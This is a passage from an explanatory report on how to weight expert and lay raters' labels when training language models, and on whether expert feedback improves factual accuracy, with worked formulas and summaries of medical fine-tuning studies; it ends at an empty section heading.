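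These failures don't justify going back to lay raters. The people who found the errors were mostly other experts, often using AI tools, and the GPQA results suggest that lay raters would have done little better than chance.

### When expertise helps

The gap between insiders and outsiders in GPQA suggests that specialty matters most. Even among chemists, someone who works on catalysts may know little about drug design. In *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked eight chemists, five of them faculty members, to answer questions about why a feature of a molecule produces a given effect. The official answers came from published papers, which the chemists could not see at that stage. At least five of the eight chose the official answer on 94.0% of the 600 questions. One chemist working alone may have agreed with the official answers less often than the majority did, which matters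 when a developer buys only one expert's label for each question.

Experts also need to spend time checking. Mathematicians who contributed to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of test questions collected at a workshop, had to write out a full solution to each of their questions. In several cases, this revealed a mistake, and they corrected their answer. They already knew enough to find the mistake but had not worked through every step. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam with a five-minute limit had little chance to do the same. More time does not guarantee success, as the outsiders in GPQA showed, and specialists who checked research reports without help were right only 60.8% of the time.

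A third influence is whether people in a field find out about their mistakes. A pharmacist who dispenses the wrong dose may hear from ward staff the same day. A doctor who sees a patient once may never learn that the diagnosis was wrong, and can repeat the error for years with growing confidence. None of the studies above compared fields with good and poor feedback, so the support for this condition is indirect. The Leipzig contributors often revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after seeing how AI models replied. Discussions among contributors led to more corrections, including some of major errors. Experts have fewer chances to learn this way in fields where reviewers cannot settle who is right, as happened with much of the engineering and humanities material in Humanity's Last Exam.

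### Why a credential is a weak guide to a single label

A degree or job title shows that someone once met a standard across a whole field, but the accuracy of a label depends on whether that person knows the particular fact, remembers it correctly and has checked it. Suppose a chemist is right 95% of the time within their specialty and 65% of the time elsewhere, and 30% of the questions they receive are within it. Their overall accuracy is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 65%, or 74%. A developer who relies on the credential will treat every label as 74% reliable, which is too low for questions within the specialty and too high for the rest.

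Averages also hide differences in accuracy between people with the same credential. Two cardiologists may have identical qualifications, but if only one has kept up with recent trials, a developer couldn't tell from their job titles which of them to believe about a new drug. Testing both on questions with known answers would help, because it measures their current accuracy on the topic. However, those answers must be correct and up to date, or the cardiologist who knows the newer evidence will appear less accurate.

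## How can training give expert judgements more weight?

A developer can give expert judgements more weight by estimating how often each rater is right and letting accurate raters' labels count for more. For true/false questions the best weights are known. If raters judge independently, the vote of a rater who is right with probability $p$ should have the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The developer adds up the weights of the votes for "true" and for "false", and chooses the answer with the larger total. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors.

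The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. A rater who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to say "true" about a true claim as about a false one, so a "true" from this rater multiplies the odds that the claim is true by nine. Independent votes each multiply the odds, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero. A rater who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so a "true" from them is evidence that the claim is false.

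A specialist who is right 90% of the time has a weight of $\ln 9$, or 2.20. A lay rater who is right 65% of the time has a weight of 0.62. Three lay raters who agree with one another have a combined weight of 1.86, so the specialist outweighs them, but four have a combined weight of 2.48 and outweigh the specialist. Both decisions are close, since the specialist has a 58% chance of being right against three lay raters and a 43% chance against four.

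If one specialist and four lay raters on such a panel have equal votes, the majority is right 84% of the time, while the specialist alone is right 90% of the time. The weighted vote is right 90.4% of the time, so the lay raters add almost nothing to the specialist's accuracy. Without the specialist, a majority vote would need 17 such lay raters to reach 90%.

### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If all four lay raters looked the claim up on the same web page, their votes should count as one, with a weight of 0.62. The rule still gives them a combined weight of 2.48 and overrules the specialist, who in this case has an 83% chance of being right. Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only truly restrictive assumption.

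The rule also assumes that true and false claims are equally common, which is unlikely for the claims in a model's answers. If 90% of them are true, the odds start at nine to one in favour of any claim. When the specialist calls a claim false, the odds only fall to even. A developer who trained the model against every claim the specialist rejected would penalise as many true claims as false ones. A developer who knows roughly what share of claims are true can easily correct for this by adding the logarithm of the starting odds, here 2.20, to the "true" side of the sum.

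The last assumption, that the developer knows each rater's accuracy, is never fully met. A specialist who is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting ten out of ten on a short test. The developer would then estimate their accuracy at 100% and give them infinite weight, so no number of other raters could outvote them. Berend and Kontorovich show that no rule based on estimated accuracies is best in every case. For very short tests, they analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. If the estimates happen to be correct, the specialist has a weight of 0.40 and each lay rater 0.15, so three lay raters can outvote the specialist. This caution prevents the panel from making full use of one outstanding expert.

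A Bayesian developer avoids infinite weights by starting with an assumption about how accurate raters tend to be. If the developer first treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, a rater who scores ten out of ten gets an estimated accuracy of 11/12 and a weight of 2.40.

### Testing raters on questions with known answers

The most direct way to estimate raters' accuracy is to mix questions with known answers into their work, but telling good raters apart takes many such questions. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 200 questions per rater to distinguish one who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 80% of the time.

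Risk analysts have long used tests of this kind. Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, combines experts' estimates of uncertain quantities, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. The experts first answer questions from their field about quantities whose true values the analyst knows. For each quantity, they usually give three figures that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These figures divide the possible values into four ranges with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

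Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. Let $N$ be the number of questions, $p_k$ the probability of range $k$ and $s_k$ the share of true values that actually fell in it. The mismatch is

$$T = 2N\sum_{k} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large. Over 20 questions, such an expert would expect counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1 in the four ranges. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are so narrow that the counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, scores about 0.00014.

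If weights depended on calibration alone, an expert could earn a high weight by giving uselessly wide ranges. Cooke's method therefore multiplies the calibration score by an informativeness score, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The product is the expert's weight, unless their calibration score is below a cut-off, which makes the weight zero. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, as in this example, so they largely determine the weights.

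There is good evidence that experts need testing. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015 were statistically accurate. Overall, weighting experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting them equally.

The weights' share of the benefit is less clear. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used data on 530 experts to compare ways of producing a single best estimate. Combining the experts' full ranges improved on a plain average of their middle figures by 65% with performance weights and by 46% with equal weights. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were.

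Cooke is an author of both papers, and critics have questioned how he tested the method. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that an earlier comparison, covering 45 studies, tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. That comparison also measured success by the product of calibration and informativeness, which the method itself is based on. Later comparisons set the weights on some of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights still did better, though they lost some accuracy.

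Another objection is that the tests are too short. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe argued that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

A test with related questions provides less information about an expert's calibration than the number of questions suggests. A single unexpected event that affects all the quantities in a test can make a well-calibrated expert miss many of them. In Calleo's simulations, the usual scoring rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. A developer who uses 20 questions about one class of drugs could also wrongly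 reject well-calibrated pharmacists.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene published a procedure in 1979 that needs no known answers, because it infers each rater's accuracy from how often raters agree. If raters $i$ and $j$ make independent errors and agree on a share $a_{ij}$ of true/false questions, then

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

In the earlier example, the specialist agrees with each of two lay raters on 62% of questions, and those lay raters agree with each other on only 54.5%. A developer who knew only these three agreement rates could calculate that the raters' accuracies are 90%, 65% and 65%. Accuracies of 10%, 35% and 35% would produce the same agreement rates, so the developer also has to assume that the raters do better than chance.

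Real data are messier, with many raters who have each labelled different items. The procedure therefore works by repeated estimation.

1. Guess the correct label for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Work out how often each rater gives each label when the guessed answer is "true" and when it is "false". This records habits as well as accuracy. A rater who calls nearly everything true, for instance, will be right about true claims and wrong about false ones.
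3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Each round makes the estimates fit the labels at least as well as before, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best.

### Putting reliability into the training formula

Once a developer has weights, the simplest course is to combine the labels on each item into one verdict and train on that. The alternative is to keep every label and put each rater's reliability into the training formula. For preference comparisons, researchers add a reliability parameter $\beta$ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

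$$P(A \succ B \mid x, \beta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

A rater with a $\beta$ of zero chooses at random, and one with a high $\beta$ nearly always picks the answer with the higher reward. When the rewards differ by 1, $\beta$ equals the log-odds weight, so a rater with a $\beta$ of 2.20 picks the better answer 90% of the time, and one with a $\beta$ of 0.62 picks it 65% of the time.

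If three lay raters prefer answer $A$ and the specialist prefers $B$, a formula that treats all four alike gives $A$ a reward that is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, higher than $B$'s. With separate values of $\beta$, the best fit puts $B$ ahead by about 0.11, so the specialist narrowly outweighs the lay raters, as in the true/false vote.

This formula assumes that all raters are trying to judge the same thing. A rater who consistently prefers short answers may get a low $\beta$ without being careless or ignorant. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that the developer must first decide what to estimate, such as an average preference or a particular group's preference. The choice is easy for a drug dose because there is one correct answer.

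### Learning expertise and answers together

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate raters' expertise while training the language model itself. Their method handles questions with a fixed set of $K$ possible labels. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

$$P(\text{label } y \mid \text{question}, \text{rater } i) = \beta_i\, P_{\text{model}}(y) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

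Here $\beta_i$ runs from 0, for a rater who guesses, to 1. Training adjusts the model and all the $\beta$ values together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Under the formula, a label from a rater with a low $\beta$ is probably a guess if the model gives it a low probability. On a four-option question, a label that the model gives a probability of 5% has 64% of its normal effect on the model when the rater's $\beta$ is 0.9, and only 5% when $\beta$ is 0.2.

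Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four sets of labels from real crowdworkers. For each set, they used only the raters who agreed most and least with the correct labels. The table gives the accuracy of a 250-million-parameter model trained on several labels per item.

| Task | All labels, equal weight | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
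| Spotting personal attacks | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Spotting toxic comments | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| Judging film reviews | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Naming emotions | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% | 70.2% |

REALM did best on the first three tasks. It gained nothing on the emotions task, where the raters were trained and equally reliable, so it had no differences to use. On the other tasks, using only the best and worst raters probably made its advantage larger than it would be with an ordinary group. REALM also works when each item has only one label, which rules out majority voting and Dawid–Skene. In that setting, it beat ordinary training by 2.8 to 7.7 points on the first three tasks.

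None of these tasks involves judging whether a claim about the world is true. The closest test used PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe. The researchers simulated one rater who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. Their largest model, with 780 million parameters, got about 58% of the questions right with REALM, 44% with ordinary training and 71% when trained on correct labels. These models are tiny by current standards, and REALM cannot yet handle free-form answers, which have no fixed set of labels.

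REALM estimates expertise poorly when there are only two options. A rater who guesses will agree with the model's answer half the time, compared with one time in five when there are five options, so frequent agreement is weaker evidence of skill. On PIQA, a two-option test of practical knowledge about everyday objects, REALM gave a rater who was right 90% of the time a $\beta$ of only 0.28. Under REALM's formula, a rater with that value would be right 64% of the time, about as often as the lay rater in the earlier example.

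It still ranked the raters correctly on PIQA and trained a more accurate model. But true/false verdicts and most preference comparisons have two options, so a developer should be wary of using these values to decide how much to trust an expert. Ghiasvand and colleagues warn against treating them as exact measures of accuracy.

REALM's largest gain, 50 points on PIQA, is weak evidence of how much it would help with real raters, because two of the three simulated raters chose the wrong option 90% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to copy them and got only 26% of the questions right, far below chance. The log-odds rule would have given these raters negative weights, making their votes useful as evidence for the other option.

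### Reliability in preference training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the Dawid–Skene procedure to preference comparisons. The procedure estimates how often each rater chooses $A$, $B$ or a tie when each of these is the correct label, then infers the most probable label for each comparison. The researchers discard comparisons whose inferred label is a tie and train the language model directly on the rest.

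They also give contested comparisons less influence. Most training methods treat a three-to-two vote like a unanimous one. Here, if the five raters are equally reliable, a unanimous comparison counts about 1.7 times as much as a three-to-two split. The adjustment is mild, since even an evenly divided vote keeps half its normal weight.

The method usually helped. The Arena-Hard test measures how often a model's answers to difficult requests beat those of an older GPT-4 model. With labels from 227 raters, some of them domain experts, Llama 3 8B's win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Qwen2.5 7B's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1% under the same training method but rose under another. Huang and colleagues trained only on judgements of helpfulness and did not measure factual accuracy, so the gains don't show that the models became more truthful.

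The improvements may not come entirely from identifying reliable raters. The procedure classed 29% of the comparisons as ties, against 12% when every rater counted equally, and so removed many doubtful examples. The second set of labels did not record who gave each one, so the researchers used each label's position in the list as a substitute for the rater's identity, and the models still usually improved.

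Some raters in the first set had very low reliability scores, mainly because they had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. So an expert who judges only a few difficult questions could easily get a lower weight than a crowdworker who labels all day.

### The expertise problem

All the weights so far are based on the assumption that a rater is equally reliable on every subject. The chemist from the earlier example is right 95% of the time within their specialty and 65% of the time outside it, so their labels should have a weight of 2.94 within the specialty and 0.62 outside it. A single weight based on their overall accuracy of 74% would be 1.05, which is about a third of the correct weight within the specialty and too high outside it. If two such chemists with different specialties disagree about a question in the first one's field, single weights produce a tie. Weighting by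 topic favours the first chemist, who has a 91% chance of being right.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) named this difficulty in *The Expertise Problem*. They replaced the fixed $\beta$ in the preference formula with one that depends on the rater and the pair being compared. They then trained simulated agents on two movement tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four artificial teachers, each reliable about a different part of the task, supplied the comparisons.

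| How the teacher was chosen | Balancing (out of 1,000) | Walking (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 396 | 259 |
| Most reliable on that comparison | 756 | 890 |

Scores on the balancing task varied widely over the five runs, so the walking result is more convincing. The researchers also told the program which teacher was most reliable on each comparison, and they acknowledge that nobody has this information about real people.

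Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's expertise because they combined different parts of the task. Something similar could happen with a language model if one answer contains a medical error and the other a legal one, since a doctor and a lawyer would each recognise only one of the errors. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried choosing pairs of similar behaviours, which helped slightly with walking but lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because the agent learns little from very similar pairs. Favouring pairs that were both similar and hard for the reward model to predict raised that score to 794.

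Later methods give each rater a separate reliability for each topic. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses these reliabilities to choose both the question and the rater, but mostly treats them as already known. REALM can learn them. In one simulation, each of three raters was reliable on only one of three sets of questions, and the largest model reached 61.4% with REALM and 54.9% with ordinary training. However, REALM was given the set each question came from, so a developer with a stream of users' questions would first have to sort them by topic.

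*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's idea to panels of language models, giving each model a separate weight for each subject. These weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and resistance to unreliable models, though they were not best on every measure. A single weight for each model worked well when the model's quality was similar across subjects.

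Weighting each rater separately by topic takes more data than giving each rater a single weight. With 20 raters and ten topics, a developer has 200 accuracies to estimate. If each estimate takes about 200 questions with known answers, the raters would have to give about 40,000 answers in total before the developer could weight their labels with much confidence. Using fewer, broader topics reduces that number but hides more of the variation in a rater's accuracy within each topic.

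### When the majority is wrong

Methods that infer reliability from agreement can underrate the one expert who is right. In the earlier example, the Dawid–Skene procedure could identify the specialist because the lay raters made independent mistakes, and so agreed with the specialist more often than with each other. Lay raters who share a misconception will agree more often with each other instead.

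Imagine that a specialist and four lay raters judge 100 claims. The specialist is right about all of them. The lay raters are right about 80 and all believe the same 20 falsehoods. The procedure starts from a majority vote, so it takes the lay raters' verdicts as correct. It then estimates that they are 100% accurate and the specialist is 80% accurate, the reverse of the truth. Further rounds change nothing, and a model trained on the result learns all 20 falsehoods.

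Starting from a better guess would not solve the problem. Four independent raters who were each right 80% of the time would almost never agree on all 100 claims, so as long as the procedure assumes independence, the best explanation for agreement on every claim is that the raters are always right.

In REALM, the language model can also favour the majority's answer, because it may have learned the same misconception in pretraining. If the model gives the correct option on a four-option question a probability of only 0.1%, a label for that option from a specialist with a $\beta$ of 0.9 has less than 4% of its normal effect. The formula treats the correction as a probable guess, so it discounts expert labels most where the model is confidently wrong.

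Judging experts by agreement causes a milder version of the problem even without shared mistakes. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who estimate an expert's competence from how often they expect to agree with them. A judge who is right 65% of the time will agree with the specialist who is right 90% of the time on only 62% of questions. Taking that figure as the specialist's accuracy would reduce the specialist's weight from 2.20 to 0.49.

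Known-answer questions can correct these estimates, but only if they include some that most people get wrong. The specialist and the lay raters would all get full marks on questions drawn only from the 80 claims on which everybody agreed, but if ten questions came from the other 20, the specialist would get all ten right and the lay raters would get none. The developer has to get the answers to those questions from outside the group, since an answer key based on the raters' majority would contain the same falsehoods.

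## Does training on expert feedback make models more accurate?

Expert feedback has made models more accurate in several experiments on narrow medical tasks, but few of those experiments could show that expertise was the reason. If expert-written answers contain facts the model has not learned, training on them can teach it to make confident statements that it lacks the information to support.

Most of the medical experiments date from 2024 and used models such as Llama 2, which developers have long since replaced. The scores are out of date, but the experiments still show how expert labels can help or fail.

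### Removing unsupported claims from doctors' summaries

When patients leave hospital, a doctor often writes them a summary of their stay in plain language. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns from such summaries. The researchers took 100 from a Boston hospital, each with the section of the medical notes describing the patient's stay. Two sixth-year medical students marked every claim in the summaries that this section did not support, 286 in all. The researchers removed or replaced those claims, then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B once on the original summaries and once on the cleaned ones. They also prompted GPT-4 with five examples of each kind.

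Each version summarised the same 20 new cases. The two students counted the unsupported claims in the summaries, which were shuffled so that the students could not tell which version had written each one.

| Model and examples | Unsupported claims per summary | Key facts missing per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original summaries | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned summaries | 1.55 | 3.73 |
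| GPT-4, 5 original summaries | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned summaries | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning the examples cut Llama 2's unsupported claims by 40% without making it leave out more key facts. The counts varied a lot between summaries, so with only 20 cases, part of the difference may be due to chance. The choice of model mattered more than the cleaning, since GPT-4 with no examples did far better than Llama 2 with the cleaned ones.

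Doctors had written both sets of examples, so the experiment does not compare experts with lay people. Most of the 286 claims were probably true. A doctor may know details from talking to the patient, or from another part of the record, that were not in the section of the notes the researchers used. A model trained on such summaries learns to add similar details without a source for them. In one example, the version of Llama 2 trained on the original summaries told a patient to increase a diabetes drug to a dose that was not in the notes.

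The students' work was also closer to proofreading than to diagnosis. They compared a summary with a text they had been given, and a careful lay reader with a medical dictionary might have found many of the same claims. Even the students independently agreed on only about 1.55 of the 2.86 claims marked per summary in the doctors' summaries, and they settled the rest by discussion.

### Physicians' preferences for clinical notes

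In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 13B to turn doctor-patient conversations into clinical notes. Most of the supervision came from another AI model, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which wrote reference notes in a format that a panel of physicians had agreed on. Finally, the model wrote notes for 147 conversations, three physicians reviewed the notes, and the researchers trained the model on the physicians' preferences in two rounds.

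They used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a common way of training on comparisons without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the reward with a quantity calculated from the language model itself:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer $y$, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gave before this training, and $\lambda$ is a constant the developer chooses. An answer's reward is therefore high if training has made it more likely. Fitting the formula to the physicians' choices raises the probability of the notes they preferred relative to those they rejected.

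The reviewers said the most common problem in the first batch of notes was inaccurate or invented information. After one round of training, two of the three reviewers thought the notes were much better and contained less invented information.

In the final test, three physicians rated notes for 40 other conversations without knowing who had written each note. In 90.4% of the ratings, the model's notes were at least acceptable for accuracy, completeness and readiness for use. But this test compared the finished model with physicians and with Gemini, so it cannot isolate the effect of training on the physicians' preferences. Gemini, which no physician had trained for this task, got the highest average score on all three criteria.

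The ratings also show a problem with using experts' overall preferences as labels for accuracy. The physicians rated the model's notes slightly less accurate than human-written notes but slightly higher for readiness. Wang and colleagues suggest that physicians may tolerate small factual errors in a note that needs less editing. If so, a physician asked to pick the better of two notes will sometimes pick the less accurate one, and the model will learn from that choice.

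### Adding wrong answers to the training data

A demonstration shows a model only what to write, while a preference comparison also shows it an answer to avoid. Savage, Ma and colleagues measured how much the rejected answers add in *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024). They fine-tuned two small models on correct answers to five kinds of medical task, then trained them further with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. Unless stated otherwise, scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms.

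| Task | Source of the correct answers | Before training | After correct answers | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a urinary infection | Physicians, on cases written by GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Interpreting lab values | Physician | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Deciding who should answer a patient's message | One physician | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Deciding whether the message is urgent | One physician | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
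| Answering medical exam questions | Official answer key | 7% correct | 28% correct | 36% correct |
| Summarising hospital notes | GPT-4 | 4.11 out of 5 | 4.21 out of 5 | 4.34 out of 5 |

The changes from DPO on the first two tasks were not statistically significant. The other model, Mistral 7B, improved with DPO on the same tasks as Llama 3, except for judging urgency.

The exam questions are the best evidence about factual accuracy, because at least two physicians graded the answers to 410 new questions. The researchers drew the rejected answers used in training at random from the exam's own wrong options, so producing them took no extra work. However, the researchers added DPO after the other training, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. The rise from 7% to 28% may also come partly from the model learning what form of answer the graders expected.

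On the message tasks, a single physician labelled both the training and test messages, using one set of criteria. The higher scores show that the model learned to sort messages as that physician would, but not whether another physician would agree. The summary results are the least informative about expert feedback, because GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results.

DPO can also make right answers more likely relative to wrong ones without changing which answer the model gives. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 60% and the right answer 10%, and training changes these to 40% and 20%. The right answer is now three times as likely relative to the wrong one, but the wrong one is still more likely. *MedLLM* (2026) describes this pattern in a very small medical model, where DPO sharply widened the gap between correct and incorrect answers but accuracy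 changed little.

### Suppressing one kind of error

The largest reduction in a specific error came from an experiment in which an AI model made the labels. Radiologists often compare a chest X-ray with an earlier one, so a model trained on their reports learns to write that a shadow has grown, even when it has seen only one image. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this error in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*. They had GPT-4 edit about 20,000 reports by radiologists so that, for example, a statement that a patch had worsened said only that it was present. They then trained the model to prefer the edited reports to the originals.

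The two reports in a pair were often identical apart from a line or two. Ordinary DPO would also make the model less likely to write the accurate lines in the rejected report, so the researchers tried giving the unrelated lines half weight or no weight. They counted references to earlier scans in the reports on 1,383 test cases by searching for telltale words. For 33 of the cases, a radiologist or a trainee also checked the reports for major errors, without knowing which model had written each one.

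| Training | Lines per report that refer to an earlier scan | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.34 | 64% |
| Imitating the edited reports | 1.28 | 61% |
| DPO, all lines equal | 0.42 | 64% |
| DPO, unrelated lines at half weight | 0.28 | 85% |
| DPO, unrelated lines ignored | 0.39 | 70% |

DPO reduced the invented references by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, even though GPT-4 had missed about 40% of the references when it edited the training reports. Overall clinical accuracy did not improve. It stayed about level on automatic measures, and in an expert check of 33 cases, the version with the fewest invented references had the most major errors. The rise from 64% to 85% could be chance in such a small sample, but there is no sign that removing one kind of error made the rest of the report more reliable.

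Training the model to imitate the edited reports barely reduced its references to other images, so the rejected originals seem to have been essential. Radiologists helped compile the list of tell-tale words and write the examples that guided GPT-4's editing. Their knowledge shaped thousands of labels they never saw. This was possible because the error is easy to define, since a model given one image cannot know about another, whereas no similar rule identifies a wrong dose.

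Other researchers have asked AI models to imitate experts. In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edit clinical summaries as a medical professional might, either correcting errors or adding them, and trained smaller models on the resulting pairs. The factuality score of Llama 2 7B rose by 1.35% with DPO and 2.04% with another method. The researchers did not train a model on edits by real clinicians, so the gain doesn't show how well the imitated edits work compared with real ones.

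AI labels may also differ from human ones in ways that are hard to predict. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that AI graders' preferences between long answers with citations differed substantially from people's. In some cases, superficial features such as an answer's length or the year of a cited source seemed to influence the AI graders.

### Scientists' ratings of hypotheses

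Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected a much larger set of expert labels for *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They had AI models propose hypotheses about puzzles taken from recent preprints, and invited the preprints' authors to rate the hypotheses. After removing careless responses, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. Each set covered a hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and the scientist's willingness to pursue it.

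The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons between hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, and trained a reward model on these comparisons. The model uses the Bradley–Terry formula with an adjustment for how far apart the two ratings were. They then tested how often the model picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher, which random guessing would do half the time.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
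|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on scientists' ratings, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on scientists' ratings, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best general reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |

General reward models, which learn from preferences about ordinary chatbot answers, did little better than guessing here. Deep Research scored low partly because it rated each hypothesis separately, and AI judges tend to give nearly everything a similar middling score. When AI judges compared two hypotheses directly, they agreed with the scientists 53% to 61% of the time.

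The result shows that a reward model can learn scientists' judgements well enough to predict new ones, but not that the judgements were right. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so one that the scientists rated as likely to be true may still be false. The scientists also rated hypotheses as more probable when they resembled the ones in their own papers, so a model trained to satisfy this reward could learn to propose familiar ideas.

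Bao and colleagues point out that their reward model agrees with scientists more often than peer reviewers agree with one another, a rate they put at 61%. That figure measures agreement between different reviewers of conference papers, whereas the reward model only had to predict which of two hypotheses the same scientist would rate higher. The comparison with general reward models is also uneven, because only the new model was trained on hypotheses of this kind. A model trained on students' ratings of the same hypotheses might also have beaten the general models.

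The experiment supports asking experts about novelty and feasibility separately. A reward model trained only on novelty ratings predicted feasibility correctly 41% to 49% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that novelty ratings are a poor substitute for feasibility ratings.

### How correct answers can teach a model to guess

Expert demonstrations can lower accuracy even when every statement in them is true. A model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining. If an expert's answer contains a fact the model never learned, fine-tuning rewards the model for stating something it could only guess. The model may learn the fact, but it may also pick up a habit of guessing.

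Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They first checked which facts their model, a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2, already had by collecting 170 answers to each question across ten different prompts. If none was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They grouped the known facts by how reliably the model produced them.

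The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size that contained different kinds of fact. They measured accuracy on new questions at the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and again after 50 passes, when the model had memorised all of it.

| Facts used for training | All new questions, best stopping point | All new questions, 50 passes | Questions on well-known facts, best stopping point | Questions on well-known facts, 50 passes |
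|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known to the model | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Known but not reliably | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The last column shows that after memorising a set of true but unfamiliar facts, the model got nearly half the questions wrong about other facts it had known reliably before training. Its accuracy on new questions about unknown facts rose only to 3.2%.

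Across all the sets that mixed known and unknown facts, a simple formula described the accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to reproduce, and $u$ is the share that consists of unknown facts it has learned to reproduce. Memorising the unknown half of an evenly mixed set should therefore lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The measured fall was 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

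The damage spread to kinds of questions not in the training data. Training the model on the locations of unfamiliar places, for instance, could make it worse at naming a company's founder. This suggests that the model had picked up a general habit of answering without knowledge, rather than just confusing similar facts.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best point to stop training, it had memorised few of them, and they had done almost no harm. A developer who checks accuracy during training and stops in time can therefore avoid most of the damage in a simple case like this one. Gekhman and colleagues warn that stopping in time is harder when a model is learning many tasks at once, because each task may have a different best stopping point.

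The patient summaries that Hegselmann and colleagues studied posed a similar problem, because the doctor knew something missing from the notes, much as the writer here knows something missing from the model. Specialists' answers are probably riskier than ordinary ones, because specialists are useful for knowing uncommon facts. However, Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model and did not use answers written by specialists. Today's leading models have learned far more than that model had, so fewer of an expert's facts will be new to them.

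### Later evidence from longer answers

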